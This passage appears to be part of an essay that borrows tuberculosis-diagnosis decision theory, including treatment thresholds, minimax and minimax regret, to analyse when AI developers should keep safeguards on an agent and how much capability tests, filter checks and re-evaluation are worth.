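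For a typical patient, a negative Xpert result lowers the probability of tuberculosis from 17% to about 7.5%, so a doctor could reasonably withhold treatment. But Decroo and colleagues estimate that if the probability starts above 28%, a negative result cannot bring it below the 12% treatment threshold, so the doctor should treat without waiting for the test. In the Ugandan study they discuss, 50 of the 90 patients who started treatment had not had an Xpert test. Treating them without the test was reasonable for any whose symptoms had already put the probability above 28%.

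### How much depends on the prior

*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two limits on the probability of disease, between which a test is useful. Even a positive result would not justify treatment if the probability is below the lower limit, and even a negative result would not justify withholding treatment if it is above the upper limit. The table gives the limits for the AI example, with C at 5 and a 10% false-alarm rate.

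| How often the test catches the ability | Priors at which it can change the decision, if H is 100 | If H is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7% to 14% | 0.07% to 1.5% |
| 90% | 0.6% to 32% | 0.06% to 4.3% |
| 99% | 0.5% to 83% | 0.05% to 31% |

With H at 1,000 and a 90% test, a developer who thinks there is even a 5% chance that the ability is there should keep the safeguards on without testing for it. The same developer would find the test very useful if H were 100.

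People who agree on everything except the prior can draw opposite conclusions from the same result. Suppose two advisers put the chance that an agent has the ability at 10% and 40%, and the agent then passes the 90% test. Their estimates fall to 1.2% and 6.9%. With a 5% threshold, the first would remove the safeguards and the second would keep them. More testing could lead them to agree, but only if the new tests are good enough and independent enough of the old one.

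Doctors can base their priors on thousands of earlier patients, whereas a developer has only a few earlier models, all weaker than the new one. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that even doctors have no consensus on how to set the treatment threshold, despite several attempts to measure it. A developer should therefore work out how far the prior would have to move to change the decision. If the decision is the same at 10% and 50%, the developer doesn't need to settle which prior is right.

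### Deciding without a prior

Some developers may feel unable to defend any prior. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains two rules that do not need one. Under minimax, the developer chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. (Manski calls this maximin because he counts gains instead of losses.) Under minimax regret, the developer calculates each option's regret, which is how much worse it is than the best option in each possible state of the world. The developer then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

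| Option | Loss if the ability is absent | Loss if it is present | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | 0 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Safeguards on | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Follow the 90% test | 0.5 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 9.5 |
| Follow a perfect test | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The losses for the 90% test are averages over its possible results. Under both rules, the developer keeps the safeguards on instead of following that test, although with a 20% prior, following it would lower the average loss by 1.7.

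In this example, even a perfect test has no value under minimax, because the largest loss is 5 with or without it. The statistician Leonard Savage objected in 1954 that a person who follows minimax might ignore even extensive information, and he suggested minimax regret instead. *Minimax and the Value of Information* (Sadler, 2012) largely supports him. In some cases no experiment has any value under minimax, but it is always possible to devise one that has value under minimax regret. In this example, minimax regret favours following the test once its detection rate is above about 95%.

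Without a test, minimax regret keeps the safeguards on whenever they cost less than half the harm they avert, as if the probability of the ability were 50%. A developer who can put limits on the probability can do better. Dominitz and Manski describe a rule that keeps the safeguards on when C/H, their cost divided by the harm they avert, is below the midpoint of the probability range. If C/H is between 4% and 10.5%, the safeguards go on for a range of 1% to 20%, whose midpoint is 10.5%, but stay off for a range of 1% to 7%, whose midpoint is 4%.

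Manski also shows that when a planner can divide a population between two treatments, minimax regret favours using both, to limit the damage if either is the wrong choice. In this example, 95% of users would get the safeguards and 5% would not. Such a split is sensible for patients, because their illnesses don't depend on who gets treated, but it would be a poor policy for a public AI agent, because attackers would look for the 5% of accounts without safeguards.

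### Where the worst-case rules go wrong

Both rules gave a sensible answer in the original example because the safeguards added little loss and averted all the harm. The next table changes those assumptions but keeps the total harm at 100. Its expected-loss column uses the 20% prior and shows the loss with safeguards on, then with them off.

| Safeguards | Lower expected loss | Minimax | Minimax regret |
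|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 5, avert all the harm | On (5 against 20) | On | On |
| Cost 40, avert all the harm | Off (40 against 20) | On | On |
| Cost 60, avert all the harm | Off (60 against 20) | On | Off |
| Cost 5, avert 15% of the harm | Off (22 against 20) | On | On |
| Cost 5, avert 8% of the harm | Off (23.4 against 20) | On | Off |

Under minimax, a developer keeps expensive safeguards on as long as they cost less than the harm, however unlikely that harm is. Minimax regret lowers the limit to half the harm, which is still too high for a developer with a 20% prior. When safeguards avert only part of the harm, the threshold becomes C divided by the harm they avert. Filters that cost 5 and avert 40 have a threshold of 12.5%, so the 70% test can now justify removing them, which it couldn't before.

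Partial protection also makes drastic options look better under minimax. Suppose those filters leave a harm of 60, and the developer could instead withhold the agent at a loss of 50. The worst-case loss is 65 with filters and 50 with no release, so minimax favours withholding the agent. But at a 20% prior that the agent has the ability, the expected loss with filters is only 17. Minimax regret also favours the filters, because their largest regret is 15, compared with 50 for withholding.

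Neither rule works if the imagined worst case has no limit. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy a billion units of value, and safeguards against it would use up 400 million. The safeguards stay on under both rules, even if the chance of the catastrophe is one in a trillion, which makes the expected harm a thousandth of a unit. The decision then depends on how large a disaster people can imagine. Somebody has to set a limit and justify it, as with the design basis threat for a nuclear plant.

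Dominitz and Manski offer a way to set such a limit for dangers that nobody has listed. They give the unlisted danger a weight between 0 and 1, which is not a probability, and put bounds on how much better the safe option would be if that danger occurred. Suppose an agent has passed the 90% test, so leaving the safeguards off is better by 2.3 on the listed possibilities, and the unlisted danger has a weight of 0.01.

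If safeguards would benefit the developer by 50 to 200 in that case, that benefit adds at most 2 to the argument for caution, and the developer can leave them off. If the benefit is at least 250, the developer should turn them on. If the range is 50 to 500, the calculation gives no answer. Dominitz and Manski admit that a decision-maker may struggle to choose the weight, but with this version of the precautionary principle, critics at least have specific numbers to dispute.

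### Testing when the safeguards are always on

Even if no test result would persuade a developer to remove its safeguards, tests can help it choose which ones to use. Decroo and colleagues note that doctors may want an Xpert test for a patient they will treat regardless, because it also detects resistance to one of the main drugs. Similarly, an agent that can find software flaws but not exploit them needs different filters from one that can do both.

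Zhang and Esposito find this kind of value in their model too. A firm that can afford every repair still benefits from learning which ones are worth making. If it can afford only one, the value of knowing which fault is worse equals the difference in severity between the two.

Tests also help set the size of the safety margin. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, developers express this margin in months or in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for improvements in method.

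The margin has to be larger if the tests are likely to detect a crossing late. In one illustration by Bova and colleagues, an AI system's danger rises by one level per period. Cutting the tests' sensitivity to a quarter of its original value raises the average delay in detecting a crossing from half a period to one and a half periods. That average excludes crossings the tests never detect.

The remaining use of testing is to check that the safeguards work, which can be worth more than testing the agent's ability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a fault makes the filters useless. If there is a 20% chance that the agent has the ability and the harm would be 100, the possible fault adds 2 to the expected loss. A check that reliably finds the fault is worth up to 2, minus the cost of any repair, compared with 1.7 for the 90% capability test. If the harm is 1,000, the check is worth up to 20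 and the capability test is worth nothing.

Checking one filter takes far fewer trials than comparing two. If a filter stops all of 520 independent attacks, the developer can put its failure rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence. Kaur calculates that it takes about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that gives harmful answers 0.5% of the time and one that does so 1% of the time. With 520 prompts per model, the chance is only 23%. The same arithmetic applies to filters, so a developer could easily choose the worse of two after a small trial.

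Developers also need to check how often filters block harmless work. One of the test sets Kaur examines, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts for this purpose. Even if a filter flagged none of them, its false-alarm rate could still be above 1%. A rate below one in 1,000 matters for an agent that makes hundreds of requests per task, and to show it, a developer would need to run about 3,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

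These checks go out of date as agents, users and attackers change. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews and found that its reliability shifted even between recorded updates. After about five weeks, the uncertainty in an evaluation was as large as the biggest change they had seen from an update, though this estimate is imprecise and rests on a few abrupt shifts. In their model, the best interval between evaluations is roughly proportional to the square root of the ratio of an evaluation's cost to the rate of drift, so if an agent starts to drift four times as fast, its developer should evaluate it about twice as often.
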